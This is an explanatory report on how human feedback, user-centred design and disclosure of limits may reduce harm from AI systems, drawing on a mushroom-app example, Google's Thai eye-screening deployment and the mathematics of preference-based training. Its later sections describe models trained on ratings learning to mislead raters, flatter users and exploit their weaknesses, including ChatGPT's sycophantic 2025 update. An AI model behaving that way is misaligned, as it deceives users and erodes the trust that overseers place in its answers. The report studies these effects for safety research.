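# Human feedback, human-centred design and limitation reporting as safeguards in AI development

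## What these practices are and how they could reduce harm

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use human feedback, human-centred design and limitation reporting to make those systems safer and more useful. Standards bodies, government agencies and large technology companies all recommend these practices in some form. The advice is to involve the people who will use a system, rely on human judgements in training and testing it, measure more than one thing, and tell people about its limits. A company can do all of this and still release a product that injures someone. Judging how much the practices reduce harm therefore requires evidence about harm, but much of the evidence companies publish is about other things, such as how many tests they ran.

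Suppose a phone app names wild mushrooms from photographs and answers questions about them in sentences, and some users plan to eat what they find. The app relies on a model, which is a mathematical function that converts an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a species name. The function contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training means using examples to adjust those numbers until the outputs come closer to what the developers want. Evaluation means testing the model, preferably on photographs kept out of training. Deployment means giving it to real users.

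Much of the danger lies outside the model. Misidentifying a poisonous ingredient as edible does no damage on a test server, but it may kill a beginner who is cooking dinner. The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), states more generally that risks can come from how people use a system, who operates it and the social setting, as well as from the technology.

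### The four practices in one app

The team would involve users before anyone writes code, by going out with foragers and watching them. It may learn that beginners photograph the cap from above and leave out the base of the stem, where the death cap has a telltale sac. The team would then have the app request a second photograph, and test the new version on more beginners. This is human-centred design, a repeated cycle of studying users and their setting, stating their needs, building a version and testing it with them. It may also change the kind of answer the app gives. Google's *Responsible AI practices*, a guide for developers, suggests offering a few options where a single answer is unlikely to suit everyone, and notes that precision is technically much harder to achieve with one answer than with several. A short list would also help foragers because it could show them a deadly lookalike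 that the app ranked second.

Human judgements come from mycologists, who label the training photographs, and from raters, who compare two draft answers to a question such as "Is it safe if I boil it?" and pick the better one. Each choice is a preference rating. Developers can convert many of these ratings into a reward signal, a score used during training to make some answers more likely and others less likely. The result depends on who rates the answers and under what conditions. Google advises teams to learn the goals and experience of their annotators (the people who label or rate data) and to check their work by including questions with known answers.

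Using several measures to test a system can reveal dangerous errors that a single measure hides. Suppose two versions of a mushroom app are tested on 1,000 photographs, 20 of which show deadly species. Version A warns about 10 of the 20 and raises false alarms on 20 harmless mushrooms. It is right 970 times, an accuracy of 97 per cent. Version B catches 19 of the 20 but raises 80 false alarms, so it is right 919 times, or about 92 per cent. A developer who looked only at accuracy would release A, which misses half of the deadly mushrooms. Recall, the share of truly dangerous cases that a system catches, is 50 per cent for A and 95 per cent for B. Google gives the example of a fire alarm, which should have high recall even if it sometimes goes off when there is no fire. Recall alone would also mislead, because an app that labels every mushroom deadly scores 100 per cent.

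Developers can tell users about a model's limits. Google gives the example of a bird-identification app, whose makers might explain that they trained it on a small set of images from one region of the world. Google adds that users who know about such limits may give better feedback. Developers can also publish this information in a model card, a public document that lists a model's intended uses, test results and known limits.

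### Where the advice comes from

Human-centred design is much older than today's AI products. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces it to the personal-computer boom of the 1980s, when manufacturers built machines mainly for experts and often neglected other people's needs. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a standard for it, *Human-centred design processes for interactive systems*, in 1999. The current standard is ISO 9241-210, part of *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2025. The driftsys catalogue entry *ISO-9241-210* lists the four activities in the standard's cycle: understanding the context of use, specifying user requirements, producing design solutions and evaluating them against the requirements.

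ISO wrote the standard for people who manage the design of anything from vending machines to banking systems, and says the standard does not cover health or safety in detail. A company can use a checklist in an annex to support a claim of conformance. The mushroom team could satisfy every item on that checklist and still have established very little about poisonings.

Google presented the four practices together. It adopted its AI Principles in 2018, according to Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), and built the Responsible AI practices on them. The practices were public by early 2019, when readers criticised them in detail in the comments under *Google on Responsible AI Practices*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. They have since become less prominent. By January 2025 their old web address led to Google's AI Principles, with a single paragraph about the practices,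 although the full text remains in Chinese and English on Google's developer site for China. Google now promotes a four-phase "AI Responsibility Lifecycle" that runs from early research to monitoring after launch, and describes its current review process in its *Progress Report* (2026).

Google's People + AI Research group (PAIR) published a more practical companion, the *People + AI Guidebook*, in 2019. Its six chapters follow the development of a product, and each has a worksheet. In the first edition, teams had to identify user needs, look for places where AI could help, and design the reward function, which in effect means deciding what counts as success for the system. PAIR updated the book in May 2021, and a session at Google's 2024 developer conference, *People-centered AI*, again advertised a recent update. *Building Trusted AI Products with the PAIR Guidebook*, a Google tutorial,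 lists the questions around which PAIR reorganised the material, including how to help users calibrate their trust in a system and how to support them when something goes wrong.

Microsoft's 18 guidelines for human-AI interaction synthesise more than 20 years of research. They cover a user's first contact with a system, ordinary use, the moments when the system is wrong, and changes over time. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, the 2019 paper that introduced them, found that they were relevant across a range of interaction scenarios and identified gaps in existing knowledge. Their relevance to designers' work does not show that they reduce harm to users. Microsoft still recommends the guidelines and keeps them in its Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit, with design examples and a planning workbook.

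NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use by organisations of any size and sector. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (setting policies and responsibilities), map (finding the risks in a given setting), measure (assessing them) and manage (acting on them). NIST added a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later the White House instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0". SI stands for "Super Intelligence". An executive order made this the federal government's preferred term for AI in September 2026, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The draft keeps the four functions,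 and version 1.0 remains the latest final version.

### Three things called human feedback

Developers use the term "human feedback" for three different kinds of information, and a company that claims to have incorporated it may have collected only one of them.

During design, human feedback consists of what future users say in interviews and what researchers see when those users struggle with a prototype. Designers get this information while they can still change almost anything, including whether to build the product at all. But the users are judging something that does not exist yet or that they have tried only briefly. A beginner, for example, cannot easily predict that she would believe a confident wrong answer.

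During training, human feedback consists of ratings of the model's answers. The raters are often paid workers rather than users, and they don't see what happens to people who follow the answers. Their ratings directly change the model's parameters. If raters who know little about fungi keep preferring a friendly, definite reply to one that declines to name a mushroom, training will make a mushroom identification app more definite, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

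After launch, human feedback includes complaints, star ratings, survey answers and fault reports. Google recommends satisfaction surveys, and its 2026 report adds usage logs and social media as sources. This feedback comes from real use, but users have to notice a fault and bother to report it before the developer receives a complaint. If a mushroom identification tool wrongly labels an edible mushroom as poisonous, the user throws it away and never learns of the mistake. Even when a user gets liver failure from a mushroom the tool called safe, they phone a hospital, and the developer may not hear about it.

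A developer may use thumbs-up clicks from a launched product in the next round of training, so that each click is both a user report and a rating, with the weaknesses of both.

### From information to fewer injuries

These practices protect people only if every step in a sequence succeeds: the team gathers information, someone with authority acts on it, the product changes, people behave differently, and fewer of them come to harm as a result.

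The information may be wrong from the start. Foragers who volunteer for interviews may be experienced enough never to eat a doubtful find, and test photographs may be better than the ones users take. Google gives the example of a shoe detector trained on stock photographs that does poorly on users' phone pictures.

Sound information can also fail to reduce harm if nobody with power uses it. The researcher who discovers the missing stem photographs usually cannot postpone a launch. At Google, a Launch Review forum within its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, approves the release of models, and separate reviews cover applications. A commenter on the statistics blog wanted an example of a project that Google had dropped for failing its practices, and asked, "Is this actionable or only lip service?" That is a fair question about any such policy, because an outsider cannot tell whether a review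 that never stops anything reflects good products or a weak review.

A change can fail to fix the underlying problem. Google cautions that a quick fix such as a blocklist may not be the best solution in the long run, and that improving one measure can worsen another. The mushroom team might block the word "edible" and leave the model just as likely to confuse two species. Users may also tap through a warning without reading it. Only 19 of the 99 warnings from version B, which looked like the safer choice, are true, and people who discover this may stop heeding them.

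Better behaviour may not reduce total harm if it also increases use. Suppose the old version of a foraging app leads to one poisoning in every 10,000 meals, and its users eat 100,000 such meals a year, resulting in 10 poisonings. If a new version halves the risk, but its good reputation attracts so many new foragers that the number of meals triples, there will be 15 poisonings a year.

A practice can work fairly well at each of the five steps and still fail most of the time, because every step has to succeed. If each step had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, only about a third of attempts would reduce harm (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These figures are made up, and in a real company the steps are unlikely to be independent.

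The practices also depend on different steps to reduce harm. User research gathers information, which a manager must then act on. The training procedure acts on preference ratings automatically, so the authority lies with whoever chose the raters and wrote their instructions. Extra measures change nothing unless somebody has the power to stop a release over a bad result. Disclosure may leave the product unchanged, in which case any benefit depends on whether the user, or the organisation buying the system, reads the notice and acts on it.

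### Four levels of evidence

The weakest kind of evidence shows only that a developer followed a procedure. Google reported in 2025 that it had certified its Gemini app, Google Cloud and Google Workspace under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, and that an outside assessor had rated Google Cloud AI "mature". In 2026 it reported that one of its red teams, specialists who attack a system to find its faults, had completed over 350 exercises in a year. That number doesn't show what the exercises found or what Google changed as a result. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has similar evidence for the wider field. It reports that more organisations are adopting responsible-AI policies, though the effort is not keeping pace with deployment.

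Google's evaluations of its Gemini 3 model found reduced sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Evidence that outputs improved is more informative than a count of exercises, since a team can run hundreds of exercises without fixing any problems. However, these evaluations measured answers under test conditions, and real users ask different questions and may disregard a better answer.

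Developers have to observe users to find out whether they behaved better. The mushroom team could run an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version while others keep the old one. If more of the people who got the new warning took their find to an expert, the warning changed behaviour. The number of poisonings might still stay the same, because those who responded could be cautious people who would otherwise have thrown the mushroom away.

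Only a count of injuries can establish that harm fell, and the count needs a comparison group because injuries can fall for other reasons. Mushroom poisonings, for example, would also fall in a dry autumn when few mushrooms grow. A trial of a clinical assistant in Kenya attempted such a count by recording patients whose treatment failed. Industry-wide totals are a poor substitute. Xu cites 233 reported AI incidents in 2024, 56.4 per cent more than the year before, but the rise could reflect wider use of AI or more diligent reporting, and the total does not show how many incidents developers' precautions prevented.

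Serious harm is also rare, so studying it directly takes a very large trial. If the old app leads to one poisoning per 10,000 users over a season and the new one halves that rate, a trial needs roughly 470,000 users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. But the team can measure the improvement in recall, from 10 to 19 out of 20, on the photographs of deadly species it already has.

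## Studying users and designing with them before building

Before it has a model to test, a team can begin looking for dangers by visiting the places where people will use the system. Besides the four activities in the ISO cycle, a team considering AI faces two early decisions that are easy to skip: whether the product should use AI at all, and who it could harm, including people who will never use it.

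### Watching people work

The team can ask people about their work or watch them do it. Interviews take little staff time and are the best way to learn what someone fears or what went wrong last year, but people usually remember their work as tidier than it was. Observers notice things that nobody thinks to mention, such as a dim room. However, observation takes a lot of staff time, and people may behave differently when a stranger is watching. Observers will also probably miss rare events if they stay only a few weeks. Designers often combine the two methods in a contextual inquiry, in which a researcher sits beside someone doing the real task and asks about it as it happens.

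*Generative AI as Support, Not Replacement, in Human-Centered Design* (Talakoob, 2026) describes a project in which students studied users before designing an explanation of prices on DoorDash, a US food-delivery app. They learned that people often ordered when they were hungry or had only a short lunch break. A long explanation of the pricing algorithm, however accurate, would not have helped these users, so the students designed short cards instead.

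### Google's eye screening in Thailand

The best-known field study of this kind concerns diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness if it is not caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses took photos of patients' eyes and sent them to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to 10 weeks. Google had trained a model that could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

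The model performed very well in the laboratory. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) ran it on 25,326 stored images from Thailand's national screening programme, and it caught about 97 per cent of cases of moderate or worse disease. However, every image was gradable, meaning clear enough for a verdict. This omission is common. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of later research, cites a count of nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening that left ungradable images out of their results.

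Google researchers Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics over eight months for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. The model already existed, so they started late by the standards of human-centred design, though still before any wide release.

More than a fifth of the images got no result. Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a quality threshold, but the nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which could mean a long trip and lost work. Nurses spent time retaking images of eyes they believed were healthy. The system also had to upload each image, so the queue grew where the internet was slow. One nurse said patients had been waiting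 since 6 a.m. and her clinic screened only 10 of them in the first two hours.

An accuracy figure can hide all of this. Suppose nurses photograph 1,000 patients once each, and the system rejects 200 of the pictures and correctly assesses 95 per cent of the other 800. A study that leaves out the rejected pictures will report 95 per cent accuracy, but only 760 of the 1,000 patients get a correct answer.

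In interviews, several nurses told Beede and colleagues that doctors dismissed their readings ("They don't believe us"). The nurses hoped to use the system's results to back themselves up. The researchers might not have learned this from observation alone.

The team responded by ending the study's automatic referrals for ungradable images and having eye specialists review those images alongside the patient's records. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety, but does not say how many trips it saved.

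Later studies confirmed that the model reads clear images well. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The system caught 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who checked the same images, with about the same rate of false alarms. In a commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected gains in efficiency and patient attendance "implied but unproven". They added that a patient with a correct referral might still find no specialist available.

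Rejected images remain a problem. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from about 600,000 whom Google's system had screened in India. All the patients with severe disease in the sample got a referral. But the system rejected 20.9 per cent of the images, while human graders could not read 13.1 per cent. It rejected about a third of the images from patients over 60. The system's rejection rate was higher partly because the developers had deliberately set a high quality threshold to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis.

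The screening has nevertheless spread. Hassidim and Chou (2026), in *Google Research at The Check Up*, report over a million screenings with partners in India, Thailand and Australia. The Thai news site Sanook (2026), in *สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา*, reports that Thailand's health ministry signed an agreement with the drug company Bayer in November 2026 that includes AI eye screening and aims to raise the number of people screened from two million to four million. These figures measure only the amount of screening. A randomised trial of AI-supported screening in Tanzania, with 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, provides better evidence on what patients do next. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026), from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM), reports that 35.9 per cent of the people who needed a specialist saw one within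 eight weeks, against 18.2 per cent with standard screening. Attendance was nearly twice as high with AI-supported screening, but most people who needed a specialist still did not see one within eight weeks, and attendance alone does not show that their sight was saved.

The model may account for only part of the benefit. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* pooled six studies and found that patients were 1.89 times as likely to take up a referral after AI-assisted screening (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03), though the results varied widely between studies. The effect was largest where the health service had also reorganised its referrals, and four of the six studies used the instant result as a chance to encourage patients to go. Both are changes to the service around the model, and Beede's team had gone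 to Thailand to study that service.

### Deciding whether to use AI, and who could be harmed

A team should use what it sees in the field to help decide whether AI is the right tool. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Computing Research Association, argues that developers should start from the problem and explore solutions with the people affected, some of which may not involve AI. It helps to ask where the delay or error arises. Thailand had too few people to read images, with roughly 22,500 patients per specialist, which is a good reason to automate the reading. If the shortage had been in treatment, a faster diagnosis would mostly have lengthened the wait for treatment. For the mushroom app, the alternative might be a phone line to a mycologist, which is slower and cannot serve a million users, but a mycologist can ask to see the base of the stem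 and can refuse to guess.

A list of the people a system could harm should go well beyond its users. In the Thai case, patients made the extra trips, although nurses were the system's users. When police use facial recognition, someone they wrongly arrest may not know the software exists. Mihalcea and colleagues give the example of child welfare agencies that use algorithms to help decide where to place children, where foster children and their families have the most at stake. With the mushroom app, the forager's dinner guests eat the same meal without seeing the warning.

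One way to build the list is to ask who is harmed by each result the system can produce, whether a false alarm, a miss or no answer. Accuracy studies cover false alarms and misses, but in Thailand much of the trouble came from cases where the system gave no answer.

The team can draw up this list in an office in an afternoon, or consult outsiders who may know of victims the team has never thought of. A list made in the office is better than none. However, a long list is easy to cut when time runs short. Talakoob's group began with both DoorDash customers and couriers, then narrowed the project mainly to customers. This gave the work focus but left the couriers' side of the system largely unexplored.

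### Requirements, prototypes and revisions

Next the team turns its notes into requirements specific enough to test. Designers often sort their notes into themes on a wall, a method called affinity diagramming, and write requirements for each theme. The main choice is whether a requirement covers the model or the whole service. "The model detects 95 per cent of severe cases" is easy to test but doesn't cover waiting times. "Nine in ten patients leave the clinic with a usable result, on the clinic's own internet connection" is much harder to test, but the Thai system would have failed it from the start. A team probably wants both kinds, since a service-level target alone could tempt it to accept blurred images and let the model guess.

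A prototype can be a paper sketch or working software. Sketches take an hour to make and nobody minds throwing them away, but they don't show well what a model does when it is wrong. The team has to put in wrong answers on purpose and see whether anyone notices. Working software behaves more realistically, but by then the team has spent money and may resist bad news.

Testers usually think aloud as they work through a task. Specialists can also inspect the design against a list of known principles, such as Microsoft's guidelines, which is quicker but identifies only the problems they expect users to have. Talakoob's group used both methods. Customers who saw the card understood why their order cost so much, but the inspection showed that the card gave them no way to edit the order or switch to collecting it themselves. The group changed its requirement from giving information to giving information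 that people could act on.

Talakoob's group also tried using generative AI to invent user profiles and to serve as an extra inspector. Talakoob accepts these uses as support but warns against treating the output as evidence from real users. A language model can simulate a thousand impatient customers overnight, but they may not have trouble in the same places as real customers.

After testing, the team can change the interface, the surrounding work or the model, or drop the product. Changing the work is often fastest, as with the referral rule in Thailand, but it may create work for other people, such as the specialists there who had to review the rejected images. Retraining the model takes longer but can fix the cause. Any change can create a new problem, so a team usually learns more from several small rounds of testing, with repairs in between, than from one large round.

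### How many testers it takes

Suppose a problem affects a share *p* of users, and *n* people test the prototype. Each tester escapes the problem with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them escape it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one tester meets it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a problem affects 31 per cent of users, the chance that at least one of five testers will encounter it is 1 − 0.69^5, or about 84 per cent. Small tests are therefore an efficient way to find ordinary design faults, but a very inefficient way to find rare ones.

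| Share of users affected | Chance that five testers meet the problem | Testers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | 9 |
| 10% | 41% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 29,956 |

For rare problems the last column is roughly 3 divided by *p*.

The formula assumes that testers resemble users and that their experiences are independent. Neither assumption is quite true, and the first matters a lot. On the Indian figures from Brant and colleagues, a team that photographed five patients over 60 would have an 86 per cent chance of seeing the system reject at least one image, compared with 55 per cent for five younger patients. Choosing testers deliberately can therefore help more than adding testers. If 4 per cent of an app's users are colour-blind and cannot tell its red label from its green one, five random testers have only an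 18 per cent chance of including such a user, but one colour-blind tester invited on purpose will find the fault.

User testing is good at finding harms that are common, appear quickly and affect someone present. The rejected images in Thailand met all three conditions. If a fifth of scans fail, an observer who watches 20 has about a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (somewhat less if the failures cluster in badly lit clinics). Eight months of fieldwork were useful for understanding the consequences, but a day or two of observation would probably have exposed the fault, and Google could have done that before it set the quality threshold.

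User testing of a mushroom-identification tool can't detect a poisoning rate of 1 in 10,000 meals, and no team would let its testers eat the mushrooms. Testing also misses harms that build up over months, such as a forager gradually losing the habit of checking a field guide, and harms to people who aren't present, such as dinner guests. A tester who believes a confident wrong answer will report that the session went well, so someone who knows the right answer has to be watching. For rare but foreseeable dangers, it is better to test the model directly on photographs of deadly species. Slow or unforeseen harms will mostly show up only after release.

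### Consultation without power

The methods described so far are forms of consultation, in which users supply facts and reactions and the developer makes all the decisions. In co-design, future users help make those decisions. Consultation is quicker, can reach more people, and leaves one party clearly responsible for the result. Co-design lets people whom a product could harm change its aim, or argue that it should not exist, before anyone has invested in it. But it is slow, and the few people who can spare the time may not represent the rest.

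In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) analysed research on participatory AI and interviewed researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects consulted people about particular parts of a system but did not make them active decision-makers over its life. Under practical pressure, teams also used stand-ins for the people affected, relied on user-experience staff as go-betweens, or built algorithmic models of people's preferences. Collecting preference ratings similarly leaves the decisions with the developer.

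*Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that companies benefit from a facade of participation because it helps them expand the use of AI, and that participation should let people set the agenda. *Human participants in AI research* (2023) quotes an earlier criticism by Sherry Arnstein, who called citizen participation without a redistribution of power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless". The same paper points out that the word "participant" is ambiguous. Under US research-ethics rules, it covers anyone who takes part in an experiment, even if they have no say in what gets built, so a company that reports 500 participants may mean only that 500 people took a test.

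User research also depends on who gets asked. Mihalcea and colleagues note that the computing research community has historically lacked broad representation across demographic groups, so developers who design for people like themselves will overlook many others. People recruited from outside can also be a narrow group. For example, many of the people Talakoob's group could reach did not use DoorDash often.

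The Thai study is a fair test of what consultation can achieve. Observing and talking with nurses led the researchers to a new referral rule, which probably helped patients. But the researchers, not the nurses, wrote the rule, and Google had chosen to build an automated reader with a strict quality threshold before the fieldwork began.

Defenders of consultation can point to that new rule, which spared people a harm even though nobody had handed over any power. They can also argue that power is of limited use to people who cannot foresee what a system will do. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* concedes that participants struggle to judge a system's effects at the design stage, because many appear only after long use. It proposes that people set up ways to hold developers to account before development or deployment starts. Mihalcea and colleagues want research funders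 to assess whether communities lead a project as well as whether they take part, though they admit that community-centred design may conflict with the wish to build one product for everybody.

The criticism seems to matter more when the developer and the people affected want different things. Nobody at Google wanted a fifth of the images to fail, so the researchers had good reason to act once they had seen the problem. But a firm building software to monitor warehouse workers can interview those workers at length, learn that they object to the whole idea, and use the interviews to improve the dashboard. Consultation without a veto offers people little protection in cases like that.

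### Products built with and without users

Very few studies compare the same product built with and without user involvement. The Tanzanian trial and the six pooled studies compared AI-assisted screening with ordinary care. The trial of the Kenyan clinical assistant, which its makers redesigned after early use, compared clinicians with and without the tool. Advocates often argue from hindsight. Mihalcea and colleagues say that user studies could have caught the confusing navigation and unexplained insurance terms of HealthCare.gov, the US health insurance website, before its launch in 2013. That is plausible, since these faults were common and visible, but it is a judgement about what might have happened.

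The missing experiment on user research would be expensive, because someone would have to pay several teams to build the same product and send only some of them to study users in the field. A cheaper experiment would test a single change prompted by user research. For example, Google's team could have kept the old referral rule at half of the Thai clinics for a few months and compared how many trips patients made under each rule.

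## Using people's ratings to train a model

A team can use preference ratings to directly change the answers a model produces. Thousands of ratings go into the training program, and nobody reads most of them, so a mistaken preference can affect the product without anyone intending it to.

### From comparisons to a changed model

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to continue text and trains it on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training program adjusts the model according to the reward signals those answers receive.

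The model writes far too many answers at this stage for people to score them all. Developers therefore often use preference ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer. It gives every answer a score, *r*, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which is much older than language models, converts a pair of scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

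Suppose a forager asks whether boiling makes a mushroom safe. Answer A, which explains that boiling does not remove the death cap's poison, has a score of 2. Answer B, which is vague and cheerful, has a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 per cent, that a rater will prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, because only the difference matters.

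The reward model's first scores are more or less arbitrary. If it scores A at 1 and B at 2, and the rater picks A, the formula gave that choice only a 27 per cent chance. The training program adjusts the reward model to make the raters' choices more probable across all the comparisons at once. After enough comparisons, the reward model can score answers that no person has seen. Developers usually also penalise the main model for becoming too different from its starting version, because training can otherwise produce strange text that gets a high score but nobody would want to read.

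The formula gives each answer one score for all raters. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The difference is the same whether all 100 raters found the choice close to a toss-up or 60 were certain of A and 40 were certain of B.

Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the majority's preference. With the usual form of the drift penalty, training that reaches its theoretical optimum multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((*r*A − *r*B)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so a 60–40 split among raters produces a model that gives answer A 98 per cent of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum, but it shifts the model in this direction.

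### Whose judgements to use

The ratings usually come from large numbers of paid raters who follow written instructions, which make their choices more consistent but also build in the developer's idea of a good answer. Raters see only the text, so they can miss errors in fluent answers. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that training on ratings can teach models to mislead raters about factual and programming questions. The model generally has no information about which paid rater will judge its answer, so training can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, a protection that users lack.

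Specialists catch errors that other raters miss. A mycologist would immediately reject an answer that says boiling makes poisonous mushrooms safe to eat. But specialists are scarce and expensive, and they may not notice that a beginner would misread a technically correct answer. Their knowledge also doesn't settle how much risk an adult should be free to take. For some sensitive subjects, such as conversations with people in distress, a developer can have clinicians write guidance on what makes an answer safe.

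Ordinary users know what they wanted from the system and give their opinions for free. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes user feedback as cheap, plentiful, rich in context and possibly more representative than trained annotators' judgement. It also points out that a two-way vote does not show which part of an answer the voter liked, however the buttons are designed. Williams and colleagues list further weaknesses. Users enjoy hearing that they are right, they rate an answer before its consequences appear, and they cannot see everything the system did. A few may vote dishonestly to steer the model.

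With written principles, people don't have to judge answers one at a time. A developer asks members of the public what rules a model should follow, and another model then compares draft answers against those rules. Anthropic published an experiment with this kind of public input in 2023. Principles can cover questions that no rater has seen, and outsiders can read and dispute them. They are less helpful when they conflict. For example, "be honest" and "be kind" may both have wide support, but they don't make clear how a model should answer a proud beginner who has picked the wrong mushroom.

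Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected principles and ratings from the same people. Each participant wrote instructions for an imaginary AI system, and common themes included factuality, professionalism and harmlessness. Participants also scored the importance of qualities in the abstract, and later said which had decided their choice in a real conversation. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. The design of the task may explain part of the mismatch, but a developer who collects only principles will probably get a different model from one who collects only ratings.

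### What an average hides

PRISM recruited 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries through Prolific, an online service that finds paid study participants. They held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about issues that people in their community disagree about. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, which few earlier datasets allowed.

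The ranking of the models depended on who did the rating. The model palm-2 fell four places when the researchers counted only participants in the United States, while llama-7b fell seven places among participants in Asia and mistral-7b rose seven among those in Africa. The subject mattered too, since zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial topics but not in unguided ones. Even random groups of 100 people disagreed about which of the top 10 models was best.

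Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer's choice of model. They drew a panel from the US participants, let the panel choose its favourite model, and checked how well that model suited everyone else. Small panels were more likely to pick a poor model, and panels drawn from one group tended to pick models that suited people outside the group less well. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to do better than representative panels of the same size when judged by the average for the whole population, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at that average would therefore have preferred the white panels.

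In the US sample, no model was the favourite more than 45 per cent of the time when it appeared among the four. That is well above the 25 per cent expected by chance, so people did agree to some extent, but most of the time they preferred another model. The participants were all English-speaking online workers and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, so the study may understate the disagreement. The models are now old, and their rankings have no practical use today.

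Researchers have proposed several ways to preserve disagreement in training, some of which Kirk and colleagues cite. A reward model can predict the whole spread of ratings, which would show the developer, for example, that four-fifths of people like an answer and one-fifth hate it. Training can also maximise the score of the worst-served group instead of the average. Suppose answer X scores 0.9 with 80 per cent of people and 0.2 with the other 20 per cent, while answer Y scores 0.7 with everyone. X has the higher average, 0.76 against 0.70, but Y wins under the second method because its lowest score is 0.7. The majority then gets an answer it likes less, and somebody has to decide whether that is fair. This method also protects only the groups that the developer has identified.

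A third approach is to give different people different answers. Frik and colleagues cite work from 2024 and 2025 on adapting a model to each user's feedback or to a profile inferred from the user's behaviour. This avoids imposing one group's taste on another, but the experiment by Williams and colleagues showed that a model can also adapt to a user's weaknesses.

### Why approval is not benefit

More representative ratings would still be ratings, and people can approve of an answer that harms them. Suppose the developer of the mushroom app combines two reward signals, one for quality and one for user approval. A frank answer ("I can't tell from this photo, so don't eat it") scores 0.8 on quality and 0.3 on approval. An agreeable answer ("Great find, it looks like a field mushroom!") scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight *w* and quality has the rest, the totals are:

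frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.3*w* = 0.8 − 0.5*w*

agreeable: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two answers score the same when *w* is 0.25. If approval has a fifth of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.66. If approval has three-tenths, the agreeable answer does, 0.69 to 0.65. In general, the agreeable answer scores higher when *w* is greater than the quality gap divided by the sum of the quality and approval gaps, here 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6). A developer can therefore give quality most of the weight and still train a model to flatter, if the answers differ more in approval than in quality. OpenAI thinks something similar may have contributed to its overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025, which added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

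The scores in this example are invented. Whether real training behaves this way, and whether agreeable answers hurt anyone, are matters for experiment.

### Experiments on training

In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained language models to maximise approval from simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other language models. They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training. In each round, the model held conversations with the simulated users, who rated it with a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the researchers trained it on those ratings. Their training method learns from single votes, so it needs no paired comparisons.

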